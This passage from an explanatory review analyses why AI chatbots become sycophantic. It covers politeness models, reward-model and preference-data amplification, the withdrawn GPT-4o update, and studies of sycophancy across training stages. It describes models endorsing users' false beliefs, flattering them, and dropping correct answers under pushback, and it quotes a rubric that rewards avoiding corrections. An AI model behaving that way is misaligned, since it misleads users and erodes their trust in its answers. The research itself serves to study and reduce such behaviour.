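The conflict is therefore confined to questions with unwelcome answers. If one question in twenty has such an answer, a speaker who lied on all of them would lose only five percentage points of accuracy overall. Under a general conflict, by contrast, becoming kinder would make a speaker less reliable about everything.

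### Why people say "It wasn't terrible"

"It wasn't terrible" is never the best remark in the table, yet people like to say it. Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States what Ann would say about work that deserved zero to three hearts if she wanted to be informative, kind, or both. Participants chose "It was" or "It wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad and Ann had both goals, participants favored remarks such as "It wasn't terrible".

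A version of the model with only information and kindness couldn't reproduce this preference, but the full model could. In the full model, Bob uses Ann's remark to judge both her and his poem. "It was terrible" makes her look honest but unkind, and "It was amazing" may make her look merely nice. A speaker who cared only about honesty would have no reason to say "It wasn't terrible" about a terrible poem, and one who cared only about kindness would have said something more flattering. The remark therefore suggests that she cares about both. Even allowing for its extra complexity, the full model explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than any simpler version.

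The prediction is somewhat sensitive to how word meanings are estimated. When a coded version of the model in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* used raw acceptance rates instead of the full statistical estimates, the results for "It was terrible" and "It wasn't terrible" were too close to separate.

The fitted weights suggest that much of this politeness serves the speaker's own image.

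| Ann's stated goal | Information (a) | Kindness (b) | Self-presentation (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Self-presentation has the largest weight in every row. These weights aren't shares of motivation, because the utilities have different units. The weights also depend on which goals the model includes: without self-presentation, the weight on kindness in the last row becomes 0.46. Still, the argument for an inherent conflict is about speakers who care how the listener feels, but some of the softening in this experiment may come from speakers who care how they look.

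It is also unclear how honest "It wasn't terrible" is. It is literally false if the poem is terrible, although a shrewd listener may guess the truth. If the poem is merely bad, the remark is true but doesn't tell Bob much. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue that a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest if she tells the listener less than the exchange requires. They treat honesty as a matter of degree that depends on the purpose of the exchange. By that standard, "It wasn't terrible" might be honest enough for a friend who writes for fun but not for one who is about to pay a printer for 500 copies. They also hold that careful wording can be fully honest, as long as its purpose is to help the listener.

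### Remarks that the model leaves out

In the model, kindness means only raising Bob's opinion of his poem. A remark that made him certain of the one-heart rating would have a kindness score of zero, however gently Ann phrased it. Criticism that is both kind and exact is therefore impossible by definition, so the conflict is as much an assumption of the model as a finding.

Suppose Ann could also say, "It isn't working yet, but the last stanza is strong, and I'd build the poem around it." If this were as informative as "It was terrible" and the advice were worth one extra heart to Bob, it would score higher than both "It was terrible" and "It wasn't amazing" at every weight. The lie would score highest only at weights below 0.29, instead of 0.36. If the advice were worth three hearts, the new remark would score higher than the lie even if Ann cared only about Bob's feelings, by 3.54 to 3.53.

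A defender of the inherent conflict can fairly reply that Ann can be warm while lying too. She could say, "It was amazing, and I'm so glad you read it to me." If friendly words add the same comfort to every remark, all the scores rise equally, so their order doesn't change and the conflict remains. To remove it, honesty has to offer comfort that a lie can't match, such as advice on fixing the fault, or praise that Bob can believe because Ann doesn't praise everything. Yoon and colleagues note that their model leaves out the future, and that a kind speaker who looked ahead would often have reason to be informative.

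When people can choose their own words, they also use remarks other than simple verdicts. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) collected 1,248 free responses to the same scenarios from people and three language models. Only 527 were simple verdicts like those in the original experiment, and 35 of those used a negation such as "wasn't terrible". For poor work, the models often combined a compliment with a suggestion. Human judges preferred the models' responses to people's in 66% of comparisons, but that doesn't show that a listener would have understood how poor the work was.

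People may use some polite phrases without weighing kindness against truth. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* proposes a model in which speakers also follow their community's conventions. Someone who says "not bad" may be speaking out of habit rather than to spare anyone's feelings.

### Fitting the model to language models

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same scenarios, with the speaker's real opinion stated on a scale of one to five stars, and had them pick from the same eight remarks. They then used the formula to estimate which weights would best explain the choices. They also estimated the image that each model's choices projected, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative.

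Murthy and colleagues first tested commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025, with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. With no instructions about goals, the models made choices that presented them as mostly informative. Models that reasoned first scored about 0.2 higher on this scale than those that didn't. The Anthropic and OpenAI models also put more weight on information itself with a little reasoning than with none, but Google's models showed no significant difference. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the versions without it were different models. For example, the researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o with o4-mini.

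Instructions to be informative, kind or both changed the models' weights more than people's. When told to make someone feel good, the models from all three companies put a high weight on self-presentation and projected a kind image, but put low weights on both information and actual kindness. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy. If they are right, sycophancy comes more from appearing kind than from caring how the listener feels, so a conflict between truth and compassion describes it poorly. They haven't yet confirmed the pattern in models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

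They also tracked the weights of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, during training on preference data. The datasets were UltraFeedback, whose machine-generated ratings emphasize truthfulness and following instructions, and HH-RLHF, whose human ratings emphasize helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained each model on each dataset twice, once using a reward model and once learning directly from the preferences, for eight runs in all.

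The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on kindness. But whichever dataset they were trained on, Qwen put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than Llama did, and the two models didn't converge. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model and its pretraining may matter more than the preference data.

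That conclusion is shaky for two reasons. Both starting models had already been trained as assistants, so the difference between them may have come from that stage rather than pretraining. Small models also do this task badly. When Zhao and Hawkins ran a very similar test, the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B made choices that correlated with people's at only 0.17, so weights fitted to such a model may partly reflect its errors. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached correlations of 0.66 before assistant training and 0.73 after it. These results are better evidence that a model can learn much of the human balance from text alone.

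These experiments show that how a model balances the two goals depends on its instructions and its training. They can't show whether the conflict is inherent, because the formula assumes it. Even if every speaker faces the same conflict over a bad poem, developers can influence how often a model lies.

### Questions where nobody's feelings are at stake

The argument works well for a user who is proud of a bad poem or attached to a false belief, but poorly for one who asks for the capital of France. "Paris" and "London" are equally pleasant to hear, so neither answer is kinder, and the correct one has higher utility as long as information has any weight.

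Yet the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm also made more mistakes on plain questions, even trivia. Some of the medical questions might have had unwelcome answers, but few people are hurt by the answer to a trivia question, so a conflict between kindness and truth can't directly explain the trivia errors.

The formula offers an indirect explanation. Because the weights add up to 1, more weight on kindness can mean less on information, and speakers who care less about information are more likely to pick a wrong answer by mistake. Suppose the right answer would leave the listener 95% sure of the truth and the wrong one only 5% sure, and the two answers are otherwise equal. With the fitted value of α, about 4.5, a speaker with the weights of people told to be both informative and kind would give the wrong answer about 0.9% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for a speaker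 with the weights of people told only to be kind.

But any added goal that took weight away from information would have this effect, whether or not it concerned feelings. Being brief or sounding detached could be such a goal, yet the cold-trained models lost little or no accuracy. The fixed total is also just a convenience of the model. A speaker can care more about something else without caring less about accuracy, as when a doctor learns a better bedside manner but cares just as much about the diagnosis.

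The table of remarks supports only the claim that Ann can't maximize both kindness and information when the poem is bad. She can still sometimes increase both. Suppose she had planned to say "It was okay," which by the tutorial's measurements leaves Bob only 0.3% sure of the true rating and has a kindness score of 2.64. Switching to "It wasn't terrible" would raise those figures to 1.3% and 2.68. She has to choose between kindness and information only when no available remark is better on both counts. A warm model that gets a trivia question wrong hasn't reached that point, since it could correct the answer and keep its friendly wording.

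## The case that reward models and preference data create the tradeoff

A warm model that gives a wrong answer could usually have given the right one in the same friendly tone. The preference-data explanation for the error is that raters somewhat prefer replies that agree with the user, and reinforcement learning turns this preference into a strong tendency for the model to agree.

### From one rater's choice to a model's habit

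Suppose again that raters compare the warm falsehood about the flat Earth with the cold truth, and six in ten pick the falsehood. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between the replies' scores, r₁ and r₂:

P(first reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

To reproduce a 60% preference for the falsehood, the reward model has to score it about 0.41 higher than the truth (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4). The gap is the same whether the raters liked the sympathy or the agreement.

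In an idealized version of reinforcement learning, training then multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of optimization, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before training, it afterwards gives the falsehood 60% of the time when β is 1, 77% when β is 3 and 88% when β is 5. A modest majority among raters can therefore produce a chatbot that gives the reply that majority prefers nearly every time.

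### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred a reply. The regression correctly predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features captured most of what such a model learns.

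Other things being equal, a reply that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to be preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it. Rewarding agreement conflicts with rewarding truthfulness only when the user is wrong.

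Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore reflects a preference for fuller answers. The false replies were also unusually polished, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

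Human raters also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder topics. These raters weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so when they chose a falsehood, it was probably because they found it convincing, not because it flattered them. They also couldn't look anything up. Better-informed raters could fix that problem, but they might still enjoy being told they were right.

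Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) narrow the case considerably in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user is often correct, so a preference for agreement need not be a preference for sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test sample, these grades matched the majority verdict of human labelers 92% of the time.

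They applied this method to HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare replies from different models, and Community Alignment contains choices that people in five countries made among four replies. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
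|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favored agreement with valid claims more than agreement with invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern by a 23-point margin, the strongest sign of sycophantic preferences in the study. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like flattery and models learn to supply it.

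The small overall margins are less reassuring than they look because ties were common. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In the example above, strong optimization turned a similar preference, six in ten, into a near-certainty. A reward model trained mostly on conversations with users who were right may also learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train models on the data to test it.

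Raters may also reward tone. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, suspected that emojis and positive sentiment influence votes, and developed a version of its rankings that adjusts for both. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress could also change which replies raters favor, though this is still a hypothesis without data. If stress shifted many raters in the same direction, collecting more ratings wouldn't average the bias away.

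### When optimization makes agreement more common

A reward model that sometimes favors agreement doesn't always make a chatbot more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized against the Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score, made an older Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a piece of writing to whether the user liked it.

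Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what determines the direction. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Take a user with a false belief, and let A be 1 for a reply that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together across the replies the base policy would give. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same replies. Optimization multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), so agreement becomes more common exactly when e^(βr) is larger on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones.

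If a share p of the base policy's replies agree, the change in that share equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where m₁ and m₀ are the average multipliers of the agreeing and correcting replies. A chatbot that almost never endorses the false belief has a p close to zero, so optimization has little agreement to amplify. Solid knowledge therefore partly protects against a biased reward.

Shapira and colleagues define the mean reward gap as the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting replies. When optimization is weak, comparing these averages is enough to predict whether agreement will increase. If the gap is positive, a little optimization increases agreement.

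The mean reward gap originates in mixed pairs, in which raters compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all mixed pairs, where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, the gap is positive if and only if B is positive. If the formula fits imperfectly, B guarantees a positive gap only when it exceeds a margin that grows with the error.

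B can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose nine-tenths of a chatbot's agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is about 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09. Very weak optimization would reduce agreement, mainly by removing the absurd replies. But at a strength of 1, optimization would raise agreement from 20% to about 25%, because the absurd replies would be nearly gone and the more plausible ones would still beat corrections. The mean reward gap can therefore mislead a developer who optimizes hard.

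### An illustration: rewarding warmth alone

A reward can increase sycophancy without favoring agreement. In this invented example, the reward model gives 1 point to any warm reply and 0 to any cold one, whether or not the reply is true. With an optimization strength of 1, training multiplies the probability of every warm reply by e (about 2.72) before rescaling. The user has a false belief, and the base policy agrees with it 20% of the time.

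| Reply | Warmth linked to agreement: before | After | Warmth independent of agreement: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, agrees | 15% | 24% | 8% | 13% |
| Cold, agrees | 5% | 3% | 12% | 7% |
| Warm, corrects | 25% | 40% | 32% | 52% |
| Cold, corrects | 55% | 33% | 48% | 28% |
| **All agreeing replies** | **20%** | **27%** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **All warm replies** | **40%** | **64%** | **40%** | **64%** |

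In the linked case, three-quarters of the agreeing replies are warm, but under a third of the correcting ones are. Rewarding warmth therefore also raises agreement, from 20% to about 27%. In the independent case, 40% of each group is warm, so rewarding warmth makes the chatbot just as warm without making it more sycophantic.

The base policy also limits how much agreement can result from rewarding warmth alone. In the linked case, agreement can't exceed 37.5%, the share of the base policy's warm replies that agree, however strongly developers reward warmth. Agreement can rise above that only if the reward favors agreement itself.

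A different bias can produce almost the same result. Suppose warmth and agreement are independent in the base policy, but raters prefer agreement by six to four. The reward model then adds about 0.41 to every agreeing reply, and agreement again rises from 20% to 27%. An observer who saw only the finished chatbot couldn't tell whether the raters preferred agreement or the base model had already linked it to warmth. Better preference data would remove the raters' bias, but a developer who wanted to reward warmth would still have to deal with any link between warmth and agreement in the base model.

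### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that works in both cases. The developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief:

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

This is the smallest penalty that prevents optimization from increasing agreement. Among policies that agree no more than the base policy does, it yields the one closest to the policy unrestricted training would produce, as measured by KL divergence, which is a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

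In the linked case of the illustration, m₁ is 2.29 and m₀ is 1.54, so the penalty is about 0.40. It removes the extra sycophancy, returning agreement to 20%, but lowers the share of warm replies only from 64% to 62%, because it shifts probability from warm agreement toward warm correction. That works only if the base policy sometimes corrects people warmly, as it does in a quarter of its replies here.

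The penalty keeps optimization from making the chatbot more sycophantic but doesn't reduce the original 20%. It also requires a detector that recognizes agreement, even when a reply conveys it through selective emphasis, and a developer who knows which user beliefs are false. A chatbot trained against a flawed detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is optimal in theory but didn't train a chatbot with it. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar agreement signal from the reward.

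### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's earlier reply. For each prompt, they had a model generate 128 replies, 64 with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Several public reward models then scored the replies.

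The agreeing replies received the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply reward agreement. But 30% to 40% is a lot when the user is mistaken and the correct answer is known.

The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to test whether these scores predicted behavior. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward models scored it higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that a chatbot trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, was more sycophantic than the corresponding model before that training.

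These results support the claim that biased rewards cause sycophancy, but they don't settle whether warmth contributes. The instructions for the two sets of replies covered agreement and accuracy, not tone. If the supportive replies were also friendlier, the reward models may have been responding partly to tone. Testing all four combinations, as in the illustration, would separate the effect of tone from that of agreement.

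Another test suggests that reward models differ widely in how much they favor agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of them switched to a user's wrong answer on questions where they had otherwise favored the right one. The rate ranged from 12% for one model on a set of factual questions to 87% for another on mathematics. Removing a direction associated with agreement from the models' activations lowered the rate in 17 of 20 comparisons, but in one of the other three it rose from 76% to 89%. Developers can therefore choose a less biased reward model, but they can't rely on this method to fix a biased one.

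### What happened when users supplied the reward

The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of this mechanism in a commercial product. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it was trying to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, and relied too much on short-term feedback. The update reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

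OpenAI's launch checks hadn't stopped the problem. According to the company's longer account, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. User approval of this kind had probably helped cause the sycophancy, and here it also made the problem harder to notice.

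It is still weak evidence about the cause, because the update combined the new reward for thumbs-up clicks with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that each may have contributed, and it hasn't published a comparison that removes only the thumbs-up reward.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides controlled evidence that users like sycophancy. Its three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticized their behavior. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical chatbot. Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more inclined to return to it. The supportive replies also left them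 more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

One experiment with 804 people varied tone separately from content, so that some participants read warm criticism and others read neutral support. Participants cared about being told they were right, but warmth made no significant difference to their ratings of quality or their willingness to return. Support increased trust in the source's integrity less when the tone was warm, which was the only clear effect of warmth.

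This finding suggests that preference data from ordinary users would reward agreement directly, as the explanation requires. But it also suggests that users distinguish agreement from warmth, so a developer could train a model to disagree warmly without users liking it less than one that disagrees coldly. The evidence covers personal disputes rather than facts, and each participant saw only one kind of reply. People might judge differently if they saw a supportive reply and a critical one side by side.

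Cheng and colleagues write that 11 chatbots affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which means a difference of 49 percentage points, not a relative increase of 49%. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the chatbots about 87%, a difference of 48 points. These rates exclude replies that didn't explicitly take a side, which left only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests for a typical chatbot.

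Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a message also rates the replies, because people with a misconception tend to favor replies that share it. Chatbot Arena collects ratings this way, and its data showed by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This result fits the conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because Chatbot Arena's users also ask different questions and compare different models.

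### When another model does the judging

Developers sometimes have a language model, instead of human raters, score replies against a written rubric. This avoids the bias from raters' wish to hear that they are right, but the rubric's wording can introduce a similar one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics encouraged it. The one for supportiveness penalized replies that challenged the user's position, and the one for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

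The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each of 20 rubrics that rewarded a value, such as supportiveness, and with each of 20 rubrics that rewarded the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show a value agreed with users wrongly 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to show its opposite. This gap had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps, so optimization was amplifying it. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

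These effects are modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce them. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. Still, the rubrics make the source of the problem unusually easy to see, because a rubric that defines support as not challenging people will produce a model that doesn't challenge them. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a rubric asking for kind and accurate corrections would do the same, but the researchers didn't test one.

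### Objections to the preference-data explanation

The most direct objection is that Ibrahim and colleagues produced the effect by fine-tuning, without a reward model or new ratings. Their models had already been through preference training, though, and repeating the experiment on base models would show whether that matters. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning, so the reward can't be the only source.

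Another objection is that if raters like agreement, the bias comes from people before it enters the training. That is true, but it differs from the claim that kindness and truth inherently conflict, which concerns speakers who hold back the truth because they care about the listener. Here the problem is that listeners enjoy hearing that they are right, and a chatbot could exploit that without any concern for their feelings, as a salesman might.

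Developers can also decide how much people's liking for agreement influences a model. They choose who rates the replies, what instructions the raters follow and how strongly to optimize. The nearly neutral Community Alignment data suggest that these choices matter, though the three datasets differ in too many ways to show which choice mattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that 14 widely used models wrongly agreed with users from 0.2% to 48% of the time on the same prompts, so people's liking for agreement doesn't lead every developer to the same result.

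Better preference data won't remove the commercial temptation to flatter users. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it brings users back. A company could collect excellent preference data, train a more truthful chatbot and then lose customers to a more flattering rival.

The warm models' extra mistakes on plain questions are the hardest result to explain this way, too. A preference for agreement can't directly cause those mistakes, because the user expressed no opinion to agree with.

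The covariance formula holds for any behavior, so it can cover those errors too. If A is 1 for any wrong answer, rewarding warmth increases errors whenever the base policy's warm replies are wrong more often than its cold ones. But then the reward only amplifies a pattern that the model must have learned before anyone rated its replies.

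## The case that models learn the link from human writing

People who write warmly may also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and a model trained to predict their text would learn the two habits together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of their result, alongside raters who reward warmth over correctness. Learning from such text could produce the link even if kindness doesn't require inaccuracy and the raters aren't biased.

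After a sentence like "Oh, I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting," human writers probably console more often than they correct, so a base model learns to predict consolation. Fine-tuning that makes such openings more common also makes consolation more common, even if every fine-tuning example is accurate.

This could explain the extra errors on plain questions, which are hard to explain with the other two accounts. Chatty writing comes largely from casual conversation, while much impersonal prose comes from textbooks and encyclopedias, whose editors check facts. A model that moves toward the chatty style may also become as careless about facts as the people who usually write that way. That would fit Llama-70B's gain in accuracy after cold training. But this is a conjecture, because Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure how warmth and accuracy are correlated in the text that models learn from.

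### Models playing agreeable characters

If models have learned that nice people go along with others, they should agree more when they play nice people. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested this with 275 character descriptions, including a monk who prays for the relief of suffering and a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing manufacturers. Thirteen open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, rated every character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Each model then played each character and responded to 4,950 opinions, such as "schools should abolish grades", each ending with a question like "Don't you agree?" Agreeing scored 1, disagreeing 0, and partly agreeing or disagreeing 0.5.

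In nine of the 13 models, characters with higher agreeableness ratings agreed with users significantly more. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B. Of the other four models, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a negative correlation (−0.475), two had weakly negative correlations, and the smallest agreed with everything.

The characters' agreeableness predicted their scores well, with a correlation of 0.87, but the differences between the scores were small. The more agreeable half of Llama's characters scored 9.1% and the other half 1.0%. Across the nine models the gap ranged from about 2 to 8 points, and in GPT-OSS it was 1.5 points in the other direction. The paper's abstract gives an effect size of 2.33 (the gap divided by the typical spread among characters), but the largest in the paper's results is 1.28.

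Llama scored 36% when it played no character, four times as high as its more agreeable characters scored. In all nine models, the ordinary assistant agreed more than even the more agreeable half of the characters did. Playing someone nice therefore doesn't alone explain why these assistants agree so readily.

Some of the agreement may have reflected the characters' own values rather than sycophancy. One prompt contains the opinion that people should keep mental health problems private at work. A trauma therapist who rejects this is probably expressing her own values, and so is an executive who accepts it. To detect sycophancy, the researchers would have had to present the opposite opinion as well and see whether the same character agreed with both. Part of the correlation also comes from the questionnaire itself, because its cooperation scale measures a preference for avoiding conflict.

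The same model rated each character and then played it, so the experiment mainly shows the model's idea of an agreeable person. That idea could come from how agreeable people behave, from fiction, or from descriptions of personality that define them as accommodating. The human-writing account doesn't depend much on whether the stereotype is true, since models would learn the same link from a false one. But all 13 models had already been through assistant training, so the association may not have come from human writing.

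### Sycophancy before preference training

Base models offer a more direct test. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated political, philosophical and research opinions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, but a rerun of one of the 2022 tests found little or none in OpenAI's base models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models generally follow misleading hints much less than their aligned versions do.

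Yao and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Yao's team tested 13 versions of open models, from base to release, on multiple-choice questions with and without an inserted claim such as "I think the answer is B." A model switches to the suggested answer only if the claim reduces the original answer's lead by more than the size of that lead. The team measured the lead as the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. For example, a base model might give the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of about 1.1. A released model might give them 96% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. A claim that reduces each lead by 2 changes only the base model's answer, so the released model looks more independent even though the claim influenced it just as much.

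Measured this way, every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of claims that differed in source or wording, and the released models favored the same claim as their base models in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this influence was not deference, because merely mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing it.

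By contrast, when the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, and this difference had appeared by the end of fine-tuning, before any preference training. Pretraining therefore seems to teach models to use claims in a prompt as evidence, while later training seems to teach them to back down when a user objects.

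*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through the same stages. The table shows the average of their sycophancy scores, in percent.

| Test | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer after rebuttals | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Affirms or spares the user when giving advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 |

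Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The high base score on rebuttals seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the tests differed. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some citing sources. They also had another model judge the answers, and base models often gave garbled ones.

The advice test is the most relevant to warmth. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply during fine-tuning in all three models, so most of this behavior didn't come directly from pretraining. However, the test counts validating someone's feelings as sycophancy, and a model can do that without saying anything false, so some of the rise may just be a rise in warmth.

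Fine-tuning data also isn't a clean sample of human writing. Yang and colleagues point out that chatbots wrote a sizable share of it, and that those chatbots had already been through preference training. Raters' tastes could therefore have reached the new models indirectly. The examples that most strongly activated an internal direction linked to sycophancy tended to contain words like "glad" and "pleased," which suggests but doesn't establish a link between sycophancy and friendly language.

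Even base models may have learned from more than ordinary prose. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 checkpoints (versions saved during and after training) of 30 open models. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict presented as its own, then measured how much more often it reversed that verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. In most of the 30 models, this tendency to yield appeared before post-training. But in OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining, and in Apertus 8B it stayed low until fine-tuning. In those two models at least, examples of an assistant responding to requests seem to have mattered more than the bulk of human text.

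Human writing gives models the idea of a sycophant very early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had early versions of OLMo 3 write about a character who agrees with people regardless of the facts. They could extract a steering vector for sycophancy within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. This shows that a model can portray a sycophant, but not that it will behave like one unprompted.

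These studies test only half of the human-writing account, because they show when models start to agree with users but none varied how warmly a base model was writing. An experimenter could vary this by giving the base model transcripts in which an assistant makes the same factual points, warmly in some and coldly in others, before the user states a false belief.

### Agreement learned from neutral data

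A model can also become sycophantic from training on data that contain almost no visible sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that, when challenged, OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it. In about half of the training pairs, the response labelled better came from a large Qwen model and the one labelled worse came from a much smaller Qwen model.

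The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and this difference seems to have passed to OLMo. When the researchers trained OLMo on those pairs alone, its sycophancy rate reached 35%, and when they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

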